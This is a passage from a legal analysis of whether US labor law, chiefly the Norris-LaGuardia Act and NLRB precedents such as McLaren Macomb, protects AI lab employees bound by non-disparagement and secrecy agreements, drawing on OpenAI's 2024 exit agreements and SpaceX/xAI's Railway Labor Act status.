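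An engineer who resigns over a safety decision usually can't use that provision, but the definition of "employee" isn't limited to the employees of a particular company. The labor board has long interpreted it to include former employees. Someone who moves to another lab is also still an employee in the ordinary sense, though not of the lab she is criticizing.

Coverage of former workers has limits. In *Pittsburgh Plate Glass* (1971), the Supreme Court held that retired workers were not employees for the purpose of bargaining over their benefits. An engineer who lives on her savings and doesn't plan to work again may be in a similar position. Resigning also doesn't give a former supervisor protection for what she did while she was a supervisor.

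Leaving also makes it harder to show mutual aid or protection, since a former employee has no working conditions at the lab to improve. She has a better claim if she supports people who still work there, for instance by signing their letter against a gag term.

The 1932 Act has an advantage here because a labor dispute can involve people who no longer work for the company, and the catch-all clause isn't limited to promises made at hiring. A former employee could therefore raise Section 3 if the lab sued her over an exit agreement, though she would still have to connect her silence to concerted activity.

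### SpaceX, xAI and the Railway Labor Act

xAI's employees may have lost the NLRA's protection because their parent company, SpaceX, launches rockets. The Railway Labor Act of 1926, which the National Mediation Board helps administer, covers airlines and railroads, and SpaceX argued that it should cover SpaceX too. The company made this argument after eight of its engineers filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board in November 2022. SpaceX had fired them over an open letter criticizing Musk's posts on Twitter.

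The labor board issued a complaint against SpaceX in January 2024 but later asked the National Mediation Board for its opinion. In *53 NMB No. 8*, dated January 14, 2026, the mediation board concluded that SpaceX is a "common carrier by air." On their way to space, its rockets travel through the same airspace as airliners, and it advertises its launches to the public. It also carries letters to astronauts under a government contract, which was a separate ground for coverage. The engineers objected that SpaceX chooses its customers and has no air carrier's license. The mediation board replied that it had covered helicopter companies since 1957, that a carrier may serve a small clientele, and that a license isn't essential.

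The labor board gives such opinions "substantial deference", according to *A Ceasefire in the Jurisdictional (Star) Wars* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In February 2026 the board dismissed the engineers' case and signaled that it would stay out of future cases against SpaceX, as *Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported. A federal appeals court then dismissed SpaceX's appeal in the company's lawsuit against the labor board, according to *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (Mealey's, 2026). No court appears to have decided whether the mediation board was right.

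The National Mediation Board's opinion did not consider AI staff because SpaceX acquired xAI a few weeks later, in February 2026. Its conclusion extends to SpaceX and its employees "involved in space transportation operations." A footnote discusses a 1963 case where an appeals court refused to apply the Railway Labor Act to Pan Am employees who maintained a nuclear research station, because their work had nothing to do with flying. The Board did not follow that case because the SpaceX engineers had not argued that their work was unrelated to transportation. An engineer who trains xAI's chatbot, Grok, could make that argument.

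She would have another argument if xAI is still a separate subsidiary. When a company doesn't fly anything itself but belongs to a carrier, the mediation board traditionally asks whether the carrier controls it and whether its employees do work that airline employees traditionally do. SpaceX controls xAI, but training chatbots is not traditional airline work.

SpaceX could reply that the NLRA excludes anyone who works for an employer subject to the Railway Labor Act, whatever the person's job. This argument would be stronger if xAI's staff worked for SpaceX itself. SpaceX could also cite the labor board's dismissal letter, which disclaimed jurisdiction over "the employer," not just its rocket engineers. The xAI engineer seems to have the better legal argument, but she can't count on the current labor board to accept it.

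If she loses that argument, she would fall under the Railway Labor Act, which protects organizing and bans yellow-dog contracts but lacks the NLRA's broad protection for "other mutual aid or protection." It also makes unionizing harder, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Mediation Board’s Memo Shifts SpaceX’s Labor Landscape* (2026). The 1932 Act would then matter more to her, because it has no exception for carriers. In *Burlington Northern* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the 1932 Act barred an injunction against picketing by railroad workers.

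The eight SpaceX engineers also sued in California for retaliation and sexual harassment. On November 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that SpaceX could not force them into arbitration (Santiago, 2026, *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers' harassment case into arbitration*). The court relied on a federal law that keeps sexual harassment disputes out of forced arbitration. An engineer fired for warning about a model could not use that law unless her case also involved sexual harassment or assault.

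### Staff outside the United States

US labor law generally does not cover people who work abroad, such as those in a lab's London office. Courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the NLRA contains no such indication. In *Asplundh Tree Expert* (2004), the Third Circuit refused to apply it even to American workers whose employer had sent them to Canada temporarily. An engineer from San Francisco who organizes a protest while working in London for a few months could therefore be unprotected. A British citizen who works in San Francisco has the same rights as her American colleagues.

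London staff would have to rely mainly on British law. If a lab sued one of them in a US federal court over a gag term, she could try to invoke Section 3, because it restricts the court and doesn't mention where the employee worked. But the lab could avoid that argument by suing her in England.

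## Where the comparison with non-disparagement clauses fails

An engineer covered by the 1932 Act must still show that her promise of silence resembles the promises Congress meant to defeat. The best-known promise of silence in the AI industry is the one OpenAI asked departing employees to make until May 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years on its governance and safety teams, mainly on forecasting. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on the web forum LessWrong. On May 11 he wrote there that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organization AIWI, reports that the equity he gave up by refusing made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Gantt values the equity at about $1.7 million.

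Six days later, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement's terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). Former employees could not criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned through their time at the company.

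Vox published the documents on May 22. In a termination letter, OpenAI told departing staff to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units." A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events, but this one came with the non-disparagement and secrecy terms. In return, OpenAI offered only the equity the employee had already earned. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review it, a company representative refused.

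Most people signed. After one former employee hired a lawyer and refused, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets its staff sell their shares. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so he might have owned millions of dollars' worth of equity that he could never sell.

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so to people who refused to sign. On May 18 its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had included a provision about "potential equity cancellation." He apologized and wrote that he had not known about it. But Altman had signed the 2023 documents of the holding company that handled employees' equity. Under those documents, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not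 sign a release within 60 days, and the company had full discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it only about a month earlier. But Kwon's signature was on the termination letter, which stated the threat in plain words, so it is harder to excuse Kwon as a busy executive who missed a clause in a long document.

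Within a week of Piper's article, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A mutual provision also stops the company from criticizing the employee. Kokotajlo, who had expected to lose his units, presumably kept them.

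Outsiders can't easily check how many people OpenAI released. AIWI counts five who have publicly said they were released and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. Most of the others may have seen no reason to announce their release. OpenAI also made no firm promise about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. That covers someone who joins a competitor, but it doesn't clearly cover someone who criticizes OpenAI.

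### What the labs ask for now

OpenAI changed its paperwork voluntarily. As Bullock and Arnold point out, the law that had allowed it to propose these terms stayed the same, and any other lab could propose similar ones.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, though its employees had less at stake. McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that the company had never tied the clauses to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements, which usually offer a departing employee extra pay, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission and began removing the clauses on June 1, 2024, about a week after OpenAI released its former staff from theirs. McCandlish added that anyone who had signed one could now say so, even if the agreement had required secrecy. Anthropic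 would still honor its own obligations, for instance under mutual agreements.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on these terms in its AI Safety Index. According to AIWI, only Anthropic received the full 10 points in the January 2026 edition, for stating explicitly that neither nondisclosure nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had not publicly disclosed any such protection.

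These scores are a rough guide to what employees have signed. A company with a score of 0 may have no non-disparagement clause, because the index is based on public statements and most of the contracts are private. A high score doesn't guarantee legal protection either. AIWI warns that the protections against retaliation in OpenAI's published policy may be voluntary and not legally binding. The term "safety-related whistleblowing" is also open to interpretation. A lab might accept that it covers a report to a government agency but not an angry post on social media.

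### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was "correct" (Reuters, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). On October 5, Coxon attended a New York City Council hearing on AI safety to testify (pictured in Associated Press, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026).

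Public accounts don't appear to establish whether he was bound by a non-disparagement clause. A clause with Anthropic seems unlikely, because the company had begun removing them from its standard agreements about two years before he joined. He could still have signed an unusual agreement, and he might have chosen to ignore it.

Anthropic also couldn't threaten to take Coxon's vested equity, because he had none. Its employees must stay six months before their first equity vests, and he left after four, as Mills reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). The equity he gave up was not yet his, whereas Kokotajlo had risked equity he already owned. But Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, so if either company had a financial hold over him, it was OpenAI.

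His warning also shows what a non-disparagement clause adds to a nondisclosure agreement. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. A prediction like that need not reveal any secret, so a nondisclosure agreement might not cover it, but a promise not to criticize the company would.

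### What the comparison gets right

A non-disparagement clause can exploit unequal bargaining power much as a yellow-dog contract did. A researcher who has seven days to sign, and who stands to lose most of her family's savings if she doesn't, is in a poor position to negotiate. This is true even though AI researchers are paid far more than coal miners and most could find another job within weeks. Justice Pitney would have said, as he did in *Coppage*, that she is free to refuse. Most people signed, though Kokotajlo refused.

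Both kinds of promise also use a private contract to block something that matters to the public. In 1932 Congress decided that workers' freedom to organize was too important to let employers remove it through contracts with individual workers. The public has at least as strong an interest in hearing that a lab's new model could help someone make a biological weapon. But Congress wrote the 1932 Act to protect only the interest in workers' joint action, and a judge can't substitute another interest just because it is more urgent.

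Finally, both promises harm people who never signed them. Yellow-dog contracts exposed union organizers to injunctions and deprived other miners of a chance to hear them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post about OpenAI's agreements, points out that the company had kept many current employees from realizing that their former colleagues could not criticize it. Someone deciding whether to join OpenAI, or how much its equity was worth, could not learn from former employees that keeping the equity would require never criticizing the company.

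### Belonging to a group and speaking alone

Yellow-dog contracts kept workers out of unions, while non-disparagement clauses restrict what workers say. The difference matters because a union can speak for its members. Suppose a lab's evaluators form a union and tell the union's president that the lab has cut testing time in half. The president has promised the lab nothing, so she can call the decision reckless on television. The evaluators' non-disparagement clauses stop them from criticizing the lab themselves, but don't stop them from having a union, which yellow-dog contracts were meant to prevent.

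Most lab staff have no union, so this freedom is only theoretical for them. The president would also need facts from the evaluators, whose nondisclosure agreements might keep them from sharing those facts. Still, a judge could reasonably see a promise not to join a union as a greater threat to workers' joint action than a promise not to criticize the company.

A non-disparagement clause also differs from a yellow-dog contract in that it restricts individuals acting alone as well as groups. A miner who had signed a yellow-dog contract could still complain to his foreman about his own pay. Most of the criticism that a non-disparagement clause prevents probably has nothing to do with joint action. For example, a former employee who tells a podcast that the chief executive is vain has broken her promise, but she can't plausibly claim that she was acting for her coworkers' mutual aid or protection.

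Kokotajlo acted alone when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause. He explained that he wanted to remain able to criticize the company, although he was not yet sure what he would say. By June, a few weeks later, he had helped organize the "right to warn" letter, whose 13 signers asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, among other demands. The clause would have forbidden him to criticize OpenAI in both cases. Section 3 could plausibly have protected him only in the second, because the signers were acting together to change a term that employers impose on staff.

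The secrecy requirement in OpenAI's agreement comes closer to a yellow-dog contract than the ban on criticism does. Employees can't object together to an exit term if those who have seen it aren't allowed to tell those who will face it next. A former employee who warned her old team about the term would be discussing their conditions of employment, and if she wanted them to object together, she would have a good argument that the warning was concerted activity.

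Coal operators had reason to make their contracts known, because the case against the organizers in *Hitchman* depended partly on the organizers knowing what the miners had promised. OpenAI gained more from keeping its non-disparagement clauses secret, because outsiders could take former employees' silence as a sign that they had no complaints.

### Terms of hiring and terms of exit

Employers usually demanded a yellow-dog promise as a condition of getting or keeping a job. Companies more often ask for a non-disparagement promise when someone leaves, and they often pay for it. If a lab offers a departing engineer three months' salary for her silence, she can refuse and be no worse off. Congress was worried about workers who had to accept an employer's terms to earn a living, and she is not obviously one of them.

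Anthropic's old severance agreements seem to have been roughly of this kind. OpenAI's exit agreements differed because an employee who refused to sign could lose vested equity, which she had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual."

Ordinary contract law may be more useful than labor law against such a threat. A company generally can't enforce a new promise if all it gave in return was something it already owed. If an engineer already has a right to her units, letting her keep them gives her nothing new, so her promise of silence may not bind her. The lab would answer that her right to the units was always conditional, because the equity documents had required her to sign a release from the beginning. She could reply that a release means giving up lawsuits, and that nobody would expect it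 to include a lifetime ban on criticism. The outcome would depend on how the documents defined "release."

The lab's answer would weaken its position under the 1932 Act. If an engineer accepted the requirement when she received her equity, the promise was part of her pay, on terms the lab wrote while she worked there, and not just an agreement made when she left.

### Secrets worth keeping

An AI lab has secrets to protect, such as its training methods and the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. If a judge made every promise of silence unenforceable, the ruling could help a disgruntled engineer hand those secrets to a competitor. A coal operator who made his miners promise not to join a union was not protecting confidential information, because joining would not have revealed anything about how he dug coal.

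This is a good reason to treat nondisclosure agreements differently from yellow-dog contracts, but it doesn't justify non-disparagement clauses. If an employee has also signed a nondisclosure agreement, a non-disparagement clause adds protection for the company's reputation but not for its secrets.

Kokotajlo's case shows that an employee can be free of a non-disparagement clause and still be bound by a confidentiality agreement. He had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined OpenAI, and he stressed that it still bound him after he refused the exit terms. He could say he had lost confidence in the company, but he could not publish its unreleased research. A former employee would be in much the same position if a judge struck down their non-disparagement clause.

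Criticism and confidential information are harder to separate in some statements, such as an engineer's complaint that her lab was reckless to spend only five days testing a model. The lab could drop its disparagement claim and sue her for revealing how long the testing lasted. She would then have to argue that the length of the testing period was a working condition, not a secret.

### Punishment without a lawsuit

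The comparison is weakest on enforcement. Coal operators needed yellow-dog contracts mainly to sue union organizers, over whom they had no other power, so the contracts lost most of their value when Congress stopped federal courts from enforcing them.

A lab doesn't have this problem when it controls the equity of the former employee it wants to silence. If it sued her, it would have to prove that she had broken her promise and show how much harm she had done, and journalists covering the case would probably repeat her criticism. If the lab instead cancels her units or leaves her out of the next tender offer, she has to hire a lawyer and wait for a judgment. Section 3 limits what a federal court may do for the lab, but the lab can take either of these steps without going to court.

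A threat can be effective even if the company never carries it out. OpenAI said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity, and its former employees stayed quiet for years anyway. Suppose an engineer has $1.7 million in units and sees a one-in-ten chance of losing them if she speaks. Her expected loss is $170,000. If the units make up most of her family's savings, the risk will probably weigh on her more than that figure suggests. A researcher might accept such a cost to prevent a catastrophe, but few would accept it to publish a blog post about a rushed safety test.

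The power to exclude an employee from a tender offer may be more useful to a lab than the power to cancel her units. Cancellation is an obvious loss that she can take to a lawyer. If the lab leaves her out of a tender offer, she still owns her units, and the lab can truthfully say it has taken nothing from her. She may also be unable to prove why she was left out.

This power ends once she has sold her shares, and it matters much less at a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange, where she can usually sell without the company's help.

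### Suing for the equity

An employee who loses her equity could sue the lab herself, but Section 3 gives her no right to sue, so she would have to sue for breach of the equity agreement. The lab would cite the condition that she stay silent, and she would reply that a federal court is barred from enforcing it. The strength of her reply would depend on what the lab had done.

Her argument is strongest if she signed the exit agreement, criticized the lab together with her former colleagues, and lost her units for it. The lab's only defense is that she broke her promise. If that promise is unenforceable, the lab has no grounds for keeping the units, which she earned by working there. The lab could still object that it isn't asking the judge for any relief, and whether that objection would succeed is unsettled. But if the judge accepted the lab's defense, she would lose $1.7 million for breaking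 an unenforceable promise.

An employee who refused to sign is in a different position, because she never promised to stay silent. The lab would argue that Section 3 applies to promises, and that signing the release was only a condition for keeping the units. She could answer that she promised to meet this condition when she accepted the equity. Congress also made unenforceable a worker's promise to quit if he joins a union, which leaves him free to join but makes him lose his job if he does. An agreement to give up equity unless one accepts silence is similar, since it penalizes an employee for keeping her freedom to speak instead of forbidding her to speak.

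The breadth of the clause could help her. If she has not yet criticized the lab, there is no particular remark for the judge to assess as mutual aid or protection, so the judge has to consider the promise as a whole. A lifetime ban on all criticism would stop her from joining former colleagues in a complaint about pay or workload. The judge could still narrow the clause and enforce the rest, or hold that she should have signed the release of claims anyway. Her case would probably be stronger if she had offered to sign the release with the non-disparagement clause crossed out.

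If the lab only excludes an employee from a tender offer, Section 3 of the 1932 Act is almost useless to her. She may have made no promise for a court to refuse to enforce, and the lab has broken no obvious duty to her if its documents give it full discretion over who may sell. She could argue that the lab used this discretion in bad faith, but that is a claim under state contract law, and the 1932 Act adds little to it.

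The comparison is also weaker when an employee sues for unpaid severance. Suppose a lab agrees to pay a departing engineer $60,000 in six installments if she doesn't criticize it. After two installments she signs her former team's letter about exhausting hours, and the lab stops paying. If she sues for the remaining $40,000, she is relying on the agreement while asking the judge to ignore part of it. The lab can argue that it was paying for her silence. She would be safer if the lab sued her to recover the first $20,000, because it would then be seeking relief based on her promise, which Section 3 plainly forbids if it covers the clause. Vested equity is easier to claim than severance because her right to it comes from her past work.

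The employee would also have to get into federal court, and the company's structure could prevent that. Federal courts treat a limited liability company (LLC) as a citizen of every state where any of its members is a citizen. If a lab holds its employees' equity through an LLC and she is a member, she and the LLC count as citizens of the same state. Her contract claim would then belong in state court, which Section 3 does not bind.

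### Whether these are only differences of degree

In *Epic Systems*, Justice Ginsburg read the 1932 Act as a ban on contracts against concerted activity "of any and every kind." Someone who shares that reading would say that most of these differences are only of degree. History supports this reply. The West Virginia forms restricted speech as well as membership, and payment did not make the licorice workers' contracts or the stock plan at Vincennes Steel lawful.

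The reply is convincing on speech and on payment. Nothing in the Act's declared policy suggests that an employer may stop its workers from acting together as long as it pays them or lets them stay in a union. The reply is also fairly convincing on trade secrets, because a judge can refuse to enforce a non-disparagement clause and leave a nondisclosure agreement in force.

The comparison fails for the individual critic, because a person who speaks only for herself is not acting as part of a group, however important the subject. Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon doesn't change this, because both were warning about human extinction, and nothing in Reuters' account suggests that they were seeking better terms for Anthropic's staff.

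On enforcement, a defender of the comparison could point out that the 1932 Act did not stop employers from firing a miner who joined a union. On this view, canceling an engineer's equity is a modern way of firing her, which the Act was never meant to prevent.

That is true, but it is a reason not to rely on the Act. Miners who could still lose their jobs gained from it mainly because organizers could now reach them and an employer would struggle to replace a whole unionized workforce. A former employee has no such group behind her when a lab withholds her equity. Her old colleagues may not know, and any with unsold equity have a reason to stay out of the dispute.

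The comparison works much better for someone whose equity the lab doesn't control. If a former engineer has sold all her shares, or left before any vested, as Coxon did at Anthropic, the lab has to sue her to enforce her silence, so it needs a court as much as the coal operators did. If she criticized the lab together with other employees over their working conditions, Section 3 could deny it the court's help.

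## How the labor board treats non-disparagement clauses

An employee can challenge a non-disparagement clause before a lab sues her or cancels her equity. In *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 case about eleven hospital workers, the labor board held that a company can violate the NLRA by offering a departing employee a severance agreement with a broad non-disparagement clause, even if she refuses to sign. The rule seems to have still been in force in early December 2026, although the board now has enough votes to overturn it.

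### Eleven hospital workers

In June 2020, a hospital in Mount Clemens, Michigan, told eleven employees who had greeted patients and visitors at the surgery center that their pandemic furlough was permanent. The hospital bypassed their union and offered each of them a payment for signing a severance agreement. The union found out when one of them emailed it.

The agreement contained two gag terms, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (6th Cir. 2024). Signers could never say anything to the hospital's employees or the public that "could disparage or harm the image" of the hospital, its affiliates or their staff. They also had to keep the terms of the agreement secret from almost everyone except a spouse, a lawyer or a tax adviser. A former greeter who complained to an old colleague that her severance was too small would have broken both promises. The hospital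 could then seek an injunction, damages and its legal fees.

Under the law at the time, the clauses were probably acceptable. In two 2020 decisions, *Baylor University Medical Center* and *IGT*, the board had looked mainly at the circumstances of the offer, not the wording. Bandini sets out the test in *Counsel for the General Counsel’s Answering Brief to the Respondent’s Exceptions*, written for the board's general counsel, the official who decides which cases to prosecute. An employer could offer such clauses if:

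- the employee entered the agreement voluntarily;
- it applied only to what she did after leaving, and did not affect her accrued benefits;
- nothing else about the situation was coercive, such as an unlawful dismissal.

The board had used this test to allow non-disparagement clauses and even a promise not to help other people with claims against the employer. An administrative law judge, who hears a case before it reaches the board, applied the test to the hospital's clauses and upheld them.

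The board reversed that part of the decision in February 2023 and overruled *Baylor* and *IGT*. It held that an employer may not offer an agreement whose wording makes employees give up NLRA rights, unless the restriction is narrowly tailored. The board thought the agreement itself was coercive, regardless of the employer's other conduct, because a worker has to accept the terms to get the money. It also reasoned that when a worker promises silence, her coworkers and the board lose her help.

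The hospital's ban on criticism failed this test because it covered every subject, had no time limit and made no exception for statements that the NLRA protects. It would have stopped a former employee from helping her old colleagues with a complaint or telling a newspaper about working conditions. The secrecy clause failed too, because it would have kept her from discussing the terms with the union or with former coworkers deciding whether to accept the same offer.

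One board member, Marvin Kaplan, thought the board should have kept *Baylor*. But he agreed that this offer was unlawful because the hospital had bypassed the union, which made the circumstances coercive.

In September 2024 the Sixth Circuit enforced the board's order in full, but it found the severance offers unlawful "in light of" the hospital's failure to deal with the union. Kaplan would have reached the same result under *Baylor*, so the ruling gives little support to the idea that a broad clause is unlawful on its own. The court also did not recommend the opinion for publication, which limits its value as precedent. Most AI lab employees have no union to bypass, so a lab could argue in another court that the question is still open.

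### What a company may still ask for

*McLaren* doesn't prohibit every gag term. In March 2023 the general counsel at the time, Jennifer Abruzzo, issued guidance on clauses that might remain lawful. As Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* explains, a confidentiality clause could protect trade secrets for a period that the business could justify, and a non-disparagement clause could forbid statements that the speaker knows are false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026), Abruzzo's successor, William Cowen, withdrew the guidance and several other memos in February 2025, citing a backlog of cases. The withdrawal did not change the law, because a general counsel's memo doesn't bind the board.

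A promise not to reveal a lab's model weights should therefore be lawful. A promise to keep "confidential information" secret may not be, if the contract doesn't define the term. In May 2026 an administrative law judge applied *McLaren* in a case involving a company called Detrex and rejected a clause that left the term undefined and had no time limit. An engineer who signed a clause like that would not know whether she was allowed to mention how many people tested a model.

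The board judges a clause by everything it forbids, which helps employees whose own concerns the NLRA does not protect. Suppose an engineer leaves a lab and wants to warn the public, on her own, that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her warning is probably not protected activity. But if the lab offered her an agreement banning all criticism for life, the ban would also cover complaints about pay and staffing, so the board could find it unlawful and order the lab to drop it. The ban would then no longer bind her, even for her warning about the model.

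A lab with careful lawyers could avoid this result by forbidding former employees to criticize its models, with an exception for anything they say about pay, hours, staffing or other working conditions. The board has usually treated product quality as separate from working conditions, as it did in *Orchard Park*, so it might well consider such a clause narrow enough. The engineer still couldn't give her warning. *McLaren* therefore helps her most against a badly drafted clause.

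### Rules in handbooks and policies

Many of a lab's restrictions, such as prior-approval rules, are in policies that staff never negotiate or sign separately. The board tests workplace rules like these under a different decision, *Stericycle* (2023). According to *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (Baisden, Primm and Veneman, 2026), the general counsel must first show that a rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their rights. The board then presumes that the rule is unlawful unless the employer proves that it serves a legitimate and substantial business interest and that a narrower rule would not serve that interest.

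The board reads the rule from the point of view of an employee who depends on the job for a living. Employers' lawyers dislike this approach, and the law firm Taft complained in *A New NLRB Majority* that even neutral, common-sense handbook language had become suspect.

If a lab's handbook required approval for "any public statement about the company," an evaluator could reasonably read this as barring her from telling a reporter about her team's long hours, so the rule would be presumptively unlawful. The lab would answer that it has to protect its secrets and control who speaks in its name, but a rule limited to official statements and unpublished research would do both, so the broad version would probably fail.

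The lab would have had a better chance under the earlier test, from *Boeing* (2017), which weighed a rule's effect on employees against the employer's reasons, with no presumption either way. In *LA Specialty Produce Company* (2019), the board applied that test to a produce wholesaler's rules on confidentiality and contact with the media. It upheld the media rule because it read the rule as limiting only who could speak for the company. A board that read the lab's handbook just as generously could uphold the approval rule too.

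Even under *Stericycle*, a lab can probably require researchers to submit papers about its models for approval, because a technical paper isn't usually a complaint about working conditions. That is probably true even if a paper describes a dangerous capability, when the delay may matter a great deal.

### *Prime Communications*

For most of 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases. It returned to *McLaren* in April 2026, in a case involving one of the broadest clauses it had seen.

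Spencer Smith was a financial analyst at a Texas company that runs telecommunications stores. In November 2019 a human resources representative told him to resign or be fired. He resigned, and the company offered him $5,000 to sign a severance agreement. The non-disparagement clause was "intended to be as broad as possible" and covered publishing any information about the company, "whether true or untrue." It also barred him from calling or emailing anyone who worked there. When Smith asked whether he could still contact his friends, the representative said he could, but they could not discuss the company. The agreement also required him to keep its existence secret. He signed the same day.

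At least three other former employees had signed similar agreements. Two of them had also promised not to voluntarily help any government agency with a case against the company.

The three members of the board at the time, Murphy, Prouty and Mayer, ruled against the company in *Prime Communications, LP* (2026). James Murphy, the chairman, and Scott Mayer, both Republicans, said in a footnote that they were only following precedent. They were open to reconsidering *McLaren*, but they lacked the three-member majority needed to overrule it. Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026) points out that this three-vote requirement is a custom of the board, not a rule of law.

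The case extends *McLaren* in a way that could help people who left a lab years ago. The NLRA normally allows only six months to file a charge, and Smith filed his more than three years after signing. But the violations alleged in the complaint also included keeping the agreements in force. The administrative law judge, Eleanor Laws, found that an unlawful clause with no end date discourages employees as much later as on the day of the offer. A former lab employee who is still bound by a lifetime clause could make the same argument.

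The company also said it had assured the board's regional office that Smith's clauses were "no longer in effect." Laws noted that nobody had told Smith individually. The board ordered the company to write to every former employee who had signed and withdraw the overbroad terms. The order did not require Smith to return the $5,000. The case suggests that a lab that has stopped enforcing its old clauses should tell each signer directly, since an announcement on a web forum may not be enough.

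### *Valley Radiology*

The case most likely to overturn *McLaren* involves Leena Mammen, a radiologist in North Carolina. Her employer paid her a $50,000 signing bonus as a loan that it would forgive monthly over her first year. When she resigned in July 2023, she still owed $25,000. The employer offered to forgive that debt if she signed an agreement that included a release of claims, a non-disparagement clause and a promise not to disclose "the fact or contents" of the agreement. She did not sign or repay the money, and she filed a charge with the labor board.

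Giannasi, an administrative law judge, ruled for her in *Valley Radiology, P.A.* (2026). The decision was easy, because the employer admitted that its clauses were unlawful under *McLaren* and said it would ask the board to reverse that precedent. But Giannasi ordered the employer only to make a new offer without the clauses, and refused to order it to forgive the loan. He reasoned that the employer broke the law by offering the two clauses, and that the loan was a separate bargain the government had no good reason to rewrite.

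A lab employee who refuses to sign an exit agreement could win a similar case and recover nothing. If her money were vested equity, she would have a stronger claim to it than Mammen had to hers, because she had already earned it, whereas Mammen owed the $25,000 under her original contract.

Carey, the current general counsel, took the employer's side on the main question. In her brief, Bandini asked the board to overrule *McLaren* and find a severance agreement unlawful only if it explicitly waives NLRA rights and the waiver isn't narrowly tailored. Clauses that are merely broad or ambiguous would be allowed. If the board rejected this, Bandini wanted it to return to *Baylor*.

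Bandini argued that severance agreements let both sides avoid litigation, and that departing employees often need the money. If the board strikes down standard clauses, it prevents people from making agreements they would have chosen. The argument is fairly convincing when a company offers extra pay, as Anthropic used to do, but much less so when it offers an employee only what she already owns.

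She also noted that companies have a reason to want contractual protection from former employees, who no longer owe them loyalty and may be angry with them. Because former AI lab engineers no longer owe the lab loyalty, they have less to fear from the rule in *Jefferson Standard*, which lets employers fire disloyal staff, so a non-disparagement clause may be the main thing keeping them quiet.

Under the general counsel's test, the secrecy clause would be lawful, but Mammen's employer would still lose on part of the non-disparagement clause. Bandini concluded that this part unlawfully waived the right to help other employees with cases before the board.

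### The new majority

James Macy became the board's third Republican member in August 2026. That month, Carey issued a list of precedents to reconsider that begins with severance agreements, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026). The list also includes *Stericycle*, which she wants to overturn through a case against Honeywell. But she wrote that reducing the case backlog had priority over reshaping the law.

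Carey can weaken *McLaren* even while it remains in force, because the board hears only the cases that the general counsel's office brings. A lab employee may file a valid charge under *McLaren* that the office declines to prosecute.

The new majority's first reversal, the September ruling in *Lion Elastomers*, concerned employees' outbursts rather than gag terms. The board returned to a 2020 standard, as Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* (2026) explains, so employers can now more easily punish an engineer who swears at her manager while protesting about understaffing. The decision gives little indication of how the majority will treat *McLaren*, because it rested on procedural findings, according to Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions*.

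In October the board upheld Tesla's rule restricting use of its technology at a New York plant. It applied a 2019 ruling that was already in force, Law360 reported in *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*.

The board does not appear to have overruled *McLaren* or *Stericycle* by early December 2026. *McLaren* seems more likely to be overruled, because two of the three Republican members have already said they would reconsider it and a suitable case is before the board. Taft expects a looser test to replace *Stericycle* but doubts that the board will simply return to *Boeing*, which also drew criticism for its complexity.

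If the board overrules *McLaren*, lab employees whose charges are already pending could lose too. Laws noted in *Prime Communications* that the board usually applies a new standard to every open case, unless this would cause manifest injustice.

### Clauses that forbid mentioning themselves

OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from acknowledging that it existed. The labor board considered a similar restriction in August 2026, a week before Macy joined.

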